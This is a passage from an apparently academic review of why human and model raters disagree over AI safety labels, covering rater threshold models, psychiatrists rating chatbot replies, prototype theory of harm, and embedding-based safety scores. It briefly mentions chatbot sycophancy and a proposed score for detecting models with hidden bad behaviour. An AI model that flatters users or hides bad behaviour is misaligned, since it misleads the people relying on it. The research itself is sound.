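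In both versions, a text starts as safe and its content can only count against it. This suits a guideline under which one violation makes a text unsafe, but not a rater who labels the weight-loss reply "safe" because most of its advice is good. The advice to eat vegetables and walk daily can't lower the reply's score, so under the model, the "safe" label would have to mean that the rater doesn't mind fasting.

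Oesterling and colleagues first tested the models on labels from five language models and on the datasets' own labels. The table gives the share of new texts that each version labeled correctly. The BeaverTails texts are all about drugs, weapons and banned substances.

| Source of the labels | BeaverTails, additive | BeaverTails, either-or | WildGuardMix, additive | WildGuardMix, either-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
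| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Dataset's own labels | 90% | 91% | 76% | 77% |

Neither version is clearly better. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but only three of the five language models reached that on BeaverTails, and none did on WildGuardMix. The either-or models for WildGuardMix also caught only 48% to 62% of the texts labeled "unsafe", so the rules leave out much of what makes these raters object.

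In another test, the team told GPT-4o to play Alice, a rater who treats weapons as safe, and Bob, who treats drugs as safe. The fitted models recovered this difference, with Alice's relying on drug-related concepts and Bob's on weapon-related ones.

Alice and Bob differ in their criteria by design. A harder test would use two raters with the same criteria and different thresholds. The more cautious rater would label more texts "unsafe", and an either-or model would need additional rules to cover them. Those rules would look like additional criteria. This would happen because the method treats each concept as either present or absent. A mention of a weapon counts the same whether the instructions are vague or exact, so the models have no direct way to represent a rater who objects only to exact instructions.

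For DICES, the team added concepts for what the user and the chatbot do, such as asking a follow-up question. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels and found three common differences. Some people labelled a conversation "unsafe" because of what the user had said, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about harmful topics, which can invite the user to continue.

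These are differences in criteria because they concern which features of a conversation count. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first to a misunderstanding of the task and the other two to gaps in the policy. Their 123 raters include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so some of the misunderstanding may come from inattentive raters.

The team also fitted one model to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

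To check that such rules reflect real differences, the team took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and counted those that only the first group's distinctive rules had flagged. Distinctive rules accounted for much of the disagreement between most pairs of groups. Most groups also had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had labelled safe.

With only 350 conversations, though, a rule that requires three or four concepts at once may describe a single conversation. The Millennials' rule, for example, combines a false claim, a kind chatbot and a change of subject, and is illustrated by the flat-Earth conversation. This is weak evidence that Millennials in general want chatbots to correct false claims. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models identify what raters disagree about but not why, so a group's rule may come from its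 values, its estimate of the risk or its experience.

### A private scale for each rater

Ratings on a scale give more information about how raters rank items than binary labels do. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses such ratings without assuming that all raters share a scale. In its model, each item has an underlying severity V, which rater j perceives as fⱼ(V), where the function fⱼ is specific to that rater. For example, one rater may see a large gap in severity between a crude joke and a slur, while another sees almost none.

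They also assume that perceived severity rises with V for every rater. Under that assumption, private scales can stretch or compress the differences between items but can't reverse their order, so the model can't represent Maria and Tom's disagreement over the fast and the joke. The team's measurements can still detect reversals, because they test how well a rater's scores follow an outside judgment of what is unsafe, made either by trained raters with a guideline or by the rest of the crowd.

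One measure, weighted recall area, works out to the probability that the rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The other, monotonic precision area (MPA), tests whether each step up the scale means anything. For a scale from 0 to 4, let p(s) be the share of items with score s that the outside verdict calls unsafe. Then:

MPA = (1/6) × the sum, over every score s and every lower score i, of [p(s) − the highest p found at scores 0 to i]

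The result is at most 1, and the team replaces negative values with 0. If a rater's shares rise evenly (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9), the MPA is 0.67. If another rater's shares are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the MPA is only 0.53, because a 3 from that rater indicates no more danger than a 1.

Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to ratings of AI-generated images. Compared with the trained raters' verdicts, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, yet they distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. Compared with the crowd's verdicts, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgment may not reflect how a historically marginalised group sees harm, whereas the guideline may have been written with such groups in mind.

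The results by type of harm are better evidence of whether raters use different criteria. Latino raters had the lowest combined score of any ethnic group for sexual images (0.44, against 0.50 to 0.53 for the others), but the second highest for violent images and among the highest for biased images. Groups probably differ in which kinds of harm they judge as the guideline does, because a group that was simply more cautious or more tolerant than others would be unlikely to change rank like this.

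The team's simulations show that neither measure cleanly isolates raters' criteria. When simulated raters lowered many of their scores, as tolerant people might, weighted recall area fell and MPA barely moved. When they gave severe items random scores above zero, MPA fell instead. A low MPA can therefore come from careless use of the upper scores as well as from a different ranking.

Differences between groups are also small compared with differences within them. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) devised an index that divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so 1 means the grouping makes no difference. They found systematic group differences in DICES-350. When Mishra and colleagues calculated the index for their images, the highest value for any combination of ethnicity and gender was 1.15, for South Asian women. Chance-corrected agreement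 was 0.29 among these women and 0.25 between them and other people. So someone's group is a weak predictor of how they will rate an image, just as raters' traits explained little of the variance in PluriHarms. If raters use different criteria, most of those differences must be between people of the same background.

### One scale for everybody

Other researchers start from a single scale and look for places where it fails. The Rasch model, which Verheyen and colleagues used for furniture and sports, has an extended form for raters who answer several questions about each text. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applies it to social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, which ranged from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The model is:

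log(odds of answer k rather than k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

In this formula θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high answer on the question, α is the rater's threshold and τ is the extra difficulty of answer k. (This α differs from the α in the earlier threshold model.) Every comment has one θ for all raters, and every rater has one α for all comments, so the model assumes that raters rank comments in the same order. The researchers also used measures of fit to help identify and remove poor raters. Careful raters with different criteria also fit badly and may have been removed, so a good fit among the remaining raters is weak evidence for a single scale.

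*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with people, using the same questions and comments. A single scale described both groups fairly well, since the comments' scores on a scale fitted to the models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.916 with their scores on the human scale. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they rated comments as hateful more readily.

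Sachdeva and Boudol then allowed each model's threshold to vary by question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were significant. All nine models answered yes to the general question of whether a comment is hate speech more readily than their other answers predicted. They mostly answered yes less readily than predicted to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models seem to apply the general label loosely but the severe ones only when a comment fits them literally.

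Thresholds also varied with the group a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The less capable models flagged comments about Black people more readily than expected, while the more capable ones generally flagged them less readily. Two models can therefore rank the same two comments in opposite orders, which couldn't happen if each model had a single threshold. However, with up to 5,990 comments, even small differences can be statistically significant.

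The correlation of 0.916 doesn't rule out different criteria. The two groups of Leuven students had different ideas of sport, but their orderings matched almost as closely.

Thresholds can also move for trivial reasons, such as question order. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of moving up each step to a more hateful answer fell by nearly half. The effect was significant for the four least capable models.

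*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies a similar approach to human raters, fitting a separate Rasch model to comments about each of eight social groups. Each rater then has eight thresholds and can be cautious about insults to one group and tolerant of insults to another. But each model still assumes a single ranking of the comments in its set.

The best evidence for shared criteria among people comes from a related subject, sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users or giving in to them. For *FIGS* (2026), trained raters scored the severity of sycophancy in conversations on a four-point scale and named which of up to seven rules the chatbot had broken. They gave the same score about half the time but were within one point of each other in 91.9% of cases. The overlap between the rules that two raters named, where 1 means identical lists, averaged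 0.23, but it was 0.83 among pairs who gave the same severity score.

Keeping only the pairs with equal scores removes many of the cases where raters used different criteria, because people who notice different faults often give different scores too. The raters also took their criteria from a fixed list of rules. Both facts weaken the apparent evidence that the raters saw the same faults and differed over how serious they were.

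### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) combines safety ratings with interviews, which can show what raters were looking for. After 90 minutes of joint training, three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 replies from four language models to invented users with mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including severity of potential harm, correctness, empathy, and boundaries (being clear about the limits of an AI system).

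Agreement was poor by the team's standard, which is an intraclass correlation under 0.40. This correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening.

Much of the disagreement had a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave an average score of 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. Different thresholds would produce this pattern. The version of the intraclass correlation the team used counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, so the three could have ranked the replies fairly similarly and still got low correlations.

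C's scores for boundaries hardly depended on A's. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A had scored 4, and to 92% of all replies. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. The numbers don't support this, since a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one person always answered 4 and another always 2, alpha would be far below zero, though neither had ranked any reply above another.

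The interviews suggest that A and C were checking for different things, although from the scores alone C seems to have had the same idea of boundaries as A and a much higher standard. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Because almost no replies included the reminder C wanted, C's scores were lower than A's by a constant amount.

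The psychiatrists also had different general priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

The paper doesn't make clear whether C was harsher than A on every factor, because it is inconsistent about what a high score means. In the rubric, 5 is the best score on each factor, but in the discussion of C's harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood), a high number means more harm. If high numbers meant more harm, C was harsh throughout. If 5 was best, C was the harshest judge of boundaries and the most lenient judge of harm, which no single threshold can explain. The second reading seems more likely, because the first would mean that C considered the typical reply from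 these models close to maximally harmful.

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. A psychiatrist's score differed from the average of the three by 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and by 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference for replies that might reinforce hallucinations also rounded to 0.60, but was slightly higher than for suicide. These results are compatible with the rule that people agree about extreme cases, because it was the user's situation that was extreme. A careful reply to a suicidal person can easily be borderline, and the psychiatrists differed over how directive such a reply should be.

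The study had only three raters, and each rated every reply once, so it can't show how much of their disagreement would recur if they rated the replies again. Still, it is the clearest case of raters who seemed to differ in strictness but were using different criteria.

### How much each explanation covers

No one has measured how much of the disagreement over safety labels comes from different thresholds, different criteria, or raters' own inconsistency. The studies do allow a rough upper limit on the share due to thresholds, because if two raters differ only in threshold, the same rater is stricter every time they disagree.

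| Comparison | Disagreed | In the usual direction | In the opposite direction | Most that thresholds could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350: experts and crowd majority | 34% | 30% | 4% | 88% of disagreements |
| Psychiatrists A and C, all factors | 67% | 52% | 15% | 78% of disagreements |

Any disagreement that different thresholds can't explain must come from raters wavering or using different criteria. Thresholds could explain far less than these upper limits allow, since the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries ran almost entirely in one direction and still came from different criteria. The evidence fits a broadly shared ranking, with large differences in threshold and a smaller number of items on which criteria differ: deflections, follow-up questions, missing disclaimers, and insults to particular groups. The number of such items is unknown.

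A mixture model like the one Verheyen and Storms applied to sports could help answer this question, but nobody seems to have fitted one to safety labels. The nearest attempt is *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023), which uses a related method, latent class analysis, on labels for chatbot conversations. It sorts the utterances into two clusters and estimates how each user labels each cluster. This identifies trolls who deliberately give the wrong label every time, so their labels can be reversed and used. But it doesn't identify groups of honest raters with different criteria. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that separates incompetent raters from groups that disagree systematically, and lets each group have its own correct label. However, researchers have to specify who belongs to which group, and the image ratings suggest that demographic groups would miss most of the differences.

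DICES-350 would suit a mixture model because every rater judged every conversation, and the answers to its 16 questions would help show what each group of raters objected to. But raters judged each conversation only once, so it would still be hard to tell whether they used different criteria or were inconsistent in their own judgments.

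## Is harm organised around typical examples?

Prototype theory claims that people decide what counts as harmful by how closely it resembles a summary of typical harm. This goes further than saying that raters disagree about harm in the same pattern as students disagree about furniture. Raters could show that pattern without having a typical example in mind, because a cut-off on severity would also produce clear cases at both ends and disputes in between.

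*Concepts as Prototypes* (Hampton, 2006) lists four signs that psychologists look for in a category organised around typical examples. Some cases are uncertain because no clear rule covers them, not because people lack information (vagueness). People reliably judge some members to be better examples than others (typicality). They describe the category by features that most members have but some lack (genericity). They generally can't state a rule for deciding what belongs (opacity).

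"Harmful output" has some of these signs. Berlin and Swanda's 300 lines on harassment suggest opacity, meaning that people can't easily state the rule for membership. Opacity is a more useful sign here than typicality, because people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they can state the rule for odd numbers. Genericity, where people describe a category by features that some members lack, is also plausible. Someone asked what makes a reply harmful might say that it helps people hurt others, which is true of a bomb recipe but not of a reply that gives a worried parent the wrong dose.

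Vagueness is harder to establish for harm than for furniture because raters may disagree about the facts rather than the meaning of "harmful". The Princeton students knew what a parachute is, but a rater may not know the medical effects of a week without food.

### A template of harm

The best-developed argument that harm has a prototype comes from moral psychology. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people judge acts by comparing them with a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. Their first example is a man who "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried". Nobody knows what gishing is, but readers conclude that he did something wrong, apparently because the sentence has an agent, a victim and a causal link between them.

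An act fits the template better the more clearly all three elements are present. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face fits very well, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant hardly fits, because people don't think that toddlers form intentions or that ants feel much. Schein and Gray place murder, rape and child abuse at the centre, and say that people disagree about acts such as prostitution because the victim or the damage is harder to see.

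Their evidence resembles Rosch's. In one experiment, people quickly judged whether various acts were harmful, taking about 600 milliseconds for murder and rape, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. The order matched the one for judgments of immorality, and it held when the researchers controlled for how negative the acts seemed in general. When the researchers asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harmful act such as murder or abuse.

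The template could also explain the split over the weight-loss reply. The causal link is weak because the user has to decide to stop eating before any damage occurs. Raters may also imagine different victims, such as a healthy adult or a teenager with an eating disorder.

The theory is difficult to apply to safety labels because it is a theory of moral judgment, and Schein and Gray leave accidents out of their definition of harm because nobody intended them. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine presumably doesn't intend to hurt anyone either, but most guidelines would count the reply as unsafe. Critics have raised a similar objection about negligence, and Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, doubt more generally that such a simple template can account for the findings on moral judgment. Schein and Gray answer that people condemn drunk drivers who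 get home safely because they imagine what could have happened. That answer could also cover the wrong dose, but only by stretching "intentional agent" to include a careless company or a machine.

Differences in severity could also explain the response times. Murder is a better example of harm than gossip, but it is also far worse. People who only checked whether an act's severity passed a cut-off would probably respond fastest to the acts furthest above it, producing the same order without comparing any act with a typical example.

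### The worst example or the average one

A typical bird is average in many ways, including size, and a much larger or smaller bird is less typical. People don't judge harm this way. If they did, the best example of a harmful reply would be a moderately harmful one. Suppose the harmful replies a rater remembers have an average severity of 5 out of 10. A bomb recipe at 9 and a mild insult at 1 are equally far from that average, so they would be equally typical, and the rater would be equally likely to call either harmful.

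The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described an alternative in 1985. For some categories, people judge an item by how close it comes to an ideal, a feature that serves the category's purpose, rather than to the average member. The ideal diet food has zero calories, though almost no actual food does. Hampton reports that Barsalou found people also use ideals in ordinary categories, since their ratings of vehicles and weapons partly followed how well each did its job.

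Harm seems to have an ideal in this sense, however odd the word sounds. Most wrongs that people come across are small, such as lies, gossip and rudeness. If people's best examples reflected the average of their experience, they would offer those when asked for something morally wrong, but they offer murder and abuse. (News and fiction contain a great deal of murder, so frequency may still have something to do with it.)

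The threshold account also applies to categories organised around an ideal. Hampton says that in these categories, typicality and membership both rise along the scale. The formula that Verheyen and colleagues fitted to furniture is the same whether an item's position measures resemblance or severity, so a good fit to safety labels would not be evidence that harm is organised around a prototype.

An ideal does make the threshold depend more on what people compare an item with. Hampton's example is that a violent hamster may be much less violent than a friendly pit bull. Similarly, telling someone to go a week without food is dangerous compared with other diet advice but mild compared with the bomb recipes in a dataset. If a guideline doesn't state the comparison, each rater has to choose one, and the choice may depend on what they have just read. PluriHarms dealt with this by using examples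 to define both ends of its scale.

Severity alone can't explain what people consider a typical harm, though. If a chatbot makes an arithmetic slip in the load calculation for a footbridge, the result could kill more people than most pipe bombs, but few people would offer that reply as an example of harmful output. By contrast, the request for an insult about a hairy back is mild but easy to recognise. Hampton allows for categories in which typicality depends on both resemblance to the usual members and extremity, and harm is probably one of them.

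### When one bad feature is enough

In a category based on family resemblance, some features can make up for the lack of others. A penguin can't fly, but it still counts as a bird because it has feathers and a beak and lays eggs. Safety guidelines mostly work differently. Under DiagSafe's rules, for example, one listed harm is normally enough to label a reply harmful, however good the rest of it is.

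To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose a rater gives each suggestion in the weight-loss reply a positive value if it would do good and a negative value if it would do harm.

| Suggestion | Value |
|---|---|
| Smaller portions | +2 |
| More vegetables | +2 |
| A daily walk | +2 |
| Enough sleep | +1 |
| A week without food, with no warning | −6 |
| Total | +1 |

Two raters who agree about every line of the table can still label this reply differently. A rater who labels a reply "unsafe" when its values add up to less than zero would label this one "safe", while a rater who labels a reply "unsafe" if any suggestion scores −5 or lower would label it "unsafe".

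Under a plain sum, leaving out the daily walk would lower the total to −1 and make the chatbot's reply count as unsafe, although the danger to the user would be the same. Anyone could also make a dangerous reply count as safe by adding enough good advice. An either-or rule can miss small harms that add up. Ten remarks that belittle the user's body, at −1 each, would pass because none reaches −5, while the sum of −10 would catch them. Adding up only the harms, with no credit for good advice, catches both the fast and the ten remarks. Oesterling and colleagues' additive model does this, and it fitted raters' labels about as well as their either-or model did, so we can't tell from the labels which rule people use.

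These rules are more similar than they look. Hampton points out that comparing items with a prototype can sometimes amount to an either-or rule. If the threshold is 5 and every harmful feature has a weight of at least 5, any one feature is enough. He also mentions the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 manual of mental disorders, which adopted prototype definitions. Under such a definition, a person can be diagnosed if they have at least N of the M symptoms on a list. This is a classical definition if N equals M, because every symptom is then necessary, and an either-or rule if N is 1. For a resemblance category, N is somewhere in between. Most safety guidelines set N at 1.

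Ordinary words differ in this respect too. The lecture slides *Multidimensional adjectives* contrast birds, for which only the average over the features counts, with health. Dan's blood pressure and pulse are perfect, but his blood sugar is outside the normal range. Sam is at the bottom of the normal range on all three. Dan has the higher average (37 against 30), but he is sick and Sam is healthy. By this reasoning, the weight-loss reply is like Dan. Linguists don't all agree. Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives* describes recent work according to which speakers weight the dimensions of such adjectives by importance and add them up. "Safe" is one of her examples.

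An experiment could test which rule raters apply. Researchers would keep the wording of the advice to fast the same and vary the number of sound suggestions around it from none to ten. If raters weigh the good advice against the bad, the share who label the response harmful should fall as sound suggestions are added. If one serious violation is enough for a harmful label, that share should stay about the same.

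An either-or rule still leaves borderline cases, because somebody has to decide whether a week without food is a serious violation. The doubt is then about the worst passage in the reply rather than the whole reply.

### Fraud, slurs and wrong doses

"Harmful" also applies to things that have little in common. Unlike a slur, a phishing email is usually polite, and a reply that recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine may differ from a correct one by a single zero.

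A varied category can still have a prototype. Rosch and Mervis's least typical vehicles had hardly anything in common with each other, but each resembled cars and trucks in some way. By contrast, it's hard to think of a reply that both a phishing email and a wrong dose resemble. Both leave somebody worse off, but that happens after someone reads the text, so a rater has to work it out from knowledge of banking or medicine.

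One response is to make the prototype more abstract, as Schein and Gray do. Fraud, insult and injury all involve someone who acts and someone who suffers. They compare the different kinds of wrong to genres of music, which have different names but don't each require a separate mental mechanism. The other response is to suppose that people have several prototypes, such as a typical fraud and a typical insult, and call a reply harmful if it is close enough to any of them. Most safety guidelines already have this form, with their lists of hazard categories. The two views predict different typicality ratings. If there is one prototype with violence at its centre, people should rate even a perfect example of a phishing email as a mediocre example of harm, whereas if there are several, they should rate it about as highly as a bomb recipe.

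Schein and Gray's evidence for a single template includes responses to acts that other psychologists had treated as harmless. They cite a 1993 study in which adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil read about consensual incest, and 59% identified someone the act had harmed. Psychologists who believe in a separate moral sense of purity reply that people look for a victim only afterwards, to justify their disgust. Schein and Gray accept part of this, since their theory says that people who find an act immoral also come to see harm in it. But they maintain that people perceive harm quickly and intuitively, not as an afterthought.

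This makes the theory difficult to test with safety labels. A rater who finds a crude joke offensive may sincerely report that it harms someone, and the joke would then fit the template. If disapproving of something can lead raters to see a victim, nearly anything they dislike will fit the template, so the fit can't explain why a rater labelled the joke "unsafe".

### What "safe" means

Safe replies include a haiku, a pancake recipe, a tax calculation and a refusal to help build a bomb, which seem to have nothing in common except the absence of danger. "Safe" may therefore be more like "not furniture" than "furniture", although datasets usually present "safe" and "unsafe" as two categories of the same sort.

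Linguistic research on the words "safe" and "dangerous" also fits the idea that harm has an ideal that no actual example reaches. Rotstein and Winter, in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (2004), group the pair with "clean" and "dirty" and with "healthy" and "sick", because the first word of each pair describes a lack of something (danger, dirt, illness) and the second describes its presence. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), reach a compatible conclusion by checking which words go together. English speakers say that a treatment is "completely safe", but "completely dangerous" sounds odd because danger has no upper limit, while safety has a maximum, the point at which no danger remains.

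Kennedy and McNally also argue that an adjective whose scale has an endpoint normally takes that endpoint as its standard. "Straight", for example, means with no bend at all, whereas "tall" means taller than some norm that varies with the context. If "safe" follows the normal pattern, a safe reply contains no danger, and a single dangerous passage disqualifies it. The either-or rule would then come from the meaning of "safe" as well as from the guideline.

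Words such as "empty" and "safe" describe the endpoint of a scale, but people often use them loosely and allow exceptions. Someone can call a large theatre empty when three people are in the audience. Almost any advice carries some risk, including advice to take a daily walk, so a rater who applied "safe" strictly would have to label nearly every reply "unsafe". In practice raters have to ignore small dangers, and because each rater sets their own threshold, they can still disagree about what is safe even though the scale has an endpoint.

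"Dangerous" doesn't just mean "not safe", either. Saying that your hands aren't wet but have some water on them sounds contradictory (the example is Kennedy and McNally's), whereas saying that a road isn't dangerous but carries some risk does not. If that is right, there are things people hesitate to call either safe or dangerous, and the weight-loss reply may be one of them. A dataset that offers only "safe" and "unsafe" makes raters put such cases under one label or the other, and they might well vote differently if the choice were between "harmful" and "not harmful". This argument rests on linguists' intuitions about ordinary English, and a guideline can give "safe" a technical meaning.

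### Scoring replies by closeness to a safe prototype

If safe replies share only the absence of harm, their average should be a poor guide to safety. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content get similar embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of many safe replies gives a safe prototype, and any new reply can then be scored by how close its embedding is to that prototype. The method is attractive because it needs no examples of unsafe replies, and in 2025 other researchers had proposed a similar score for detecting models with hidden bad behaviour.

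Kadadekar used four encoders and three datasets. Human raters labelled BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. To prevent the topic from revealing the label, he used only BeaverTails prompts that had received both safe and unsafe replies, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt. From Aegis2.0 he used replies labelled by a jury of language models, without matching them by prompt. The table shows how often a randomly chosen safe reply scored higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the four encoders.

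| Dataset | Closeness to the safe prototype | Safe average minus unsafe average | Length of the reply alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (human labels) | 0.509–0.545 | 0.588–0.622 | 0.529 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (human labels) | 0.457–0.501 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.595 |
| Aegis2.0 (model labels) | 0.358–0.405 | 0.754–0.793 | 0.554 |

On the human-labelled data, closeness to the safe prototype was nearly useless as a guide to safety. Reply length was a better guide on PKU-SafeRLHF, and on Aegis2.0 unsafe replies were usually closer to the safe prototype than safe ones were. The middle column shows Kadadekar's scores for the same embeddings along the line from the average unsafe reply to the average safe one. These results were all above chance, so the embeddings did contain information about safety.

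The reason is geometrical. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow of length 1. Replies to the same prompts share a topic, so the average safe arrow and the average unsafe arrow point in almost the same direction. If the safe average has a length of 0.6 in that direction, safe replies will score 0.6 on average for closeness to the prototype. Unsafe replies will score lower, as intended, if their average reaches 0.5 in the same direction, but higher if it reaches 0.7. Safe replies alone can't be used to tell which is the case, because Kadadekar proves that any collection of them is compatible with both.

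An average of such arrows is longer when the arrows are more alike. The unsafe average was longer than the safe one in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and encoder, so in those seven the unsafe replies were more alike, as one would expect if "safe" only means the absence of harm. This support is weak because the differences were small on the human-labelled data, and the unsafe replies in Aegis2.0 may be more alike because they cover fewer topics.

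Between 80 and 634 unsafe replies, taken from other prompts, were enough to recover most of the improvement. An unlabelled mixture of replies also helped when it contained plenty of unsafe ones, but not when only 5% were unsafe. Even with an unsafe reference, these scores would make a poor filter. With one encoder on PKU-SafeRLHF, a threshold meant to let through 5% of unsafe replies accepted only 17% of safe ones, compared with 6% for the safe prototype alone.

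A classifier that scores replies by their resemblance to safe ones also needs a point of contrast. Kadadekar limits this conclusion to scores based on closeness to a single average, and other methods that learn only from safe examples may do better.

The study provides much less evidence about human concepts. Closeness between embeddings reflects how an encoder represents text, and nobody asked people how typical the replies were. Each reply in the datasets also had one of only two labels, so the results can't show whether replies that divided raters lay between the two averages. The failure of the safe prototype doesn't contradict Rosch and Mervis either, because they proposed that typicality depends partly on contrast with rival categories. Using a safe prototype alone omits that contrast, which adding an unsafe reference restores.

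### A whole with good and bad parts

An olive is a borderline example of a fruit, and half an olive is just as borderline. In the weight-loss reply, by contrast, hardly anyone would object to four of the five pieces of advice, and many raters would call the fifth unsafe on its own, so the doubt arises when someone has to give all five a single label.

Some borderline outputs do resemble the olive. In the PluriHarms example, a user asks how to open a basic lock with everyday items. Every sentence of a reply might be equally doubtful, because each step would help both a locked-out tenant and a burglar. Two replies can therefore both have a vote share of one half even though one is moderately worrying throughout and the other is mostly harmless with one dangerous passage. The word "partially" does not distinguish these cases, since it can refer to how much of the text is harmful or how harmful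 it is.

The meanings of "safe" and "unsafe" don't settle composite cases by themselves, though Kennedy and McNally's work suggests a way they might. A partially wet table is wet, but a partially full glass is not full. If "unsafe" is like "wet", a partially unsafe reply is unsafe. If "safe" is like "full", a partially safe reply is not safe. On either reading, the weight-loss reply is unsafe, and a rater who labels it "safe" has misused the word. But a rater can use "safe" loosely, as people do when they call a theatre with three people in it "empty". The label then depends on whether a week without food is small enough to ignore, which is what the raters disagreed about in the first place.

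Judging each passage separately and labelling the whole text by the worst one doesn't work either, because the passages affect one another. If the chatbot had added that nobody should fast for a week without a doctor's supervision, the same suggestion would be less dangerous. A Nazi slogan looks much worse alone than in a history lesson that quotes and explains it. Sound advice can also make a response more dangerous, since a user who recognises four sensible suggestions has more reason to trust a harmful fifth. By contrast, how clearly an olive counts as a fruit doesn't depend on the foods around it.

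Prototype theory can still describe part of the rater's judgment. The rater may compare the advice to fast with typical dangerous advice and hesitate over it much as a student hesitates over a parachute. But the rater also has to decide how much weight to give one passage relative to the others, and resemblance to typical harm doesn't determine that.

This suggests that the two kinds of borderline output differ in how consistently each rater labels them. Raters who combine passages by different rules should mostly keep to their own rule, so a reply like the one about weight loss should split them into groups whose labels stay fairly stable. Raters should waver more over a reply that is doubtful throughout. Researchers could test this by matching replies of both kinds for vote share and having the same raters label them again a month later. More labels should change for the uniformly doubtful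 replies. The repeat-labelling studies so far didn't separate the two kinds.

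## When is a rater who disagrees not mistaken?

Dataset builders who keep only the majority's label treat every rater in the minority as wrong. According to Verheyen and colleagues, psychologists stopped counting minority answers as mistakes when they abandoned the classical view of categories, and now speak of faultless disagreement or permissible variation. If the disagreement is faultless, a student who says a parachute is not a vehicle uses the word as competently as one who says it is. Both terms come from philosophers, who dispute whether faultless disagreement is possible.

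### Opposite beliefs and no mistake

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. If both know the paintings well and have thought about them, neither would gain by changing her mind. Kölbel doesn't claim that every disagreement about taste is faultless. Bob may think one film star is prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the other looked like, in which case a photograph would correct him.

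A short argument seems to show that no disagreement can be faultless. Suppose Maria believes the weight-loss reply is unsafe and Tom believes it isn't.

1. If the reply is unsafe, Tom believes something untrue.
2. If the reply isn't unsafe, Maria believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So either Maria or Tom has made a mistake.

The same argument would work for Matisse and Picasso. One could avoid the conclusion by saying that Maria only means "unsafe by my standards" and Tom "safe by mine", but then they aren't disagreeing. Kölbel prefers relativism, on which they do disagree but truth depends on a person's perspective, so Tom is at fault only if his belief is untrue from his own perspective. Others accept the argument but use "faultless" in a weaker sense. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that one person may believe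 something false even though both have followed the norms of good judgment. Kölbel finds such views puzzling because it is hard to see how someone who knows everything relevant and reasons without error could still arrive at a falsehood.

### Bald men and blue patches

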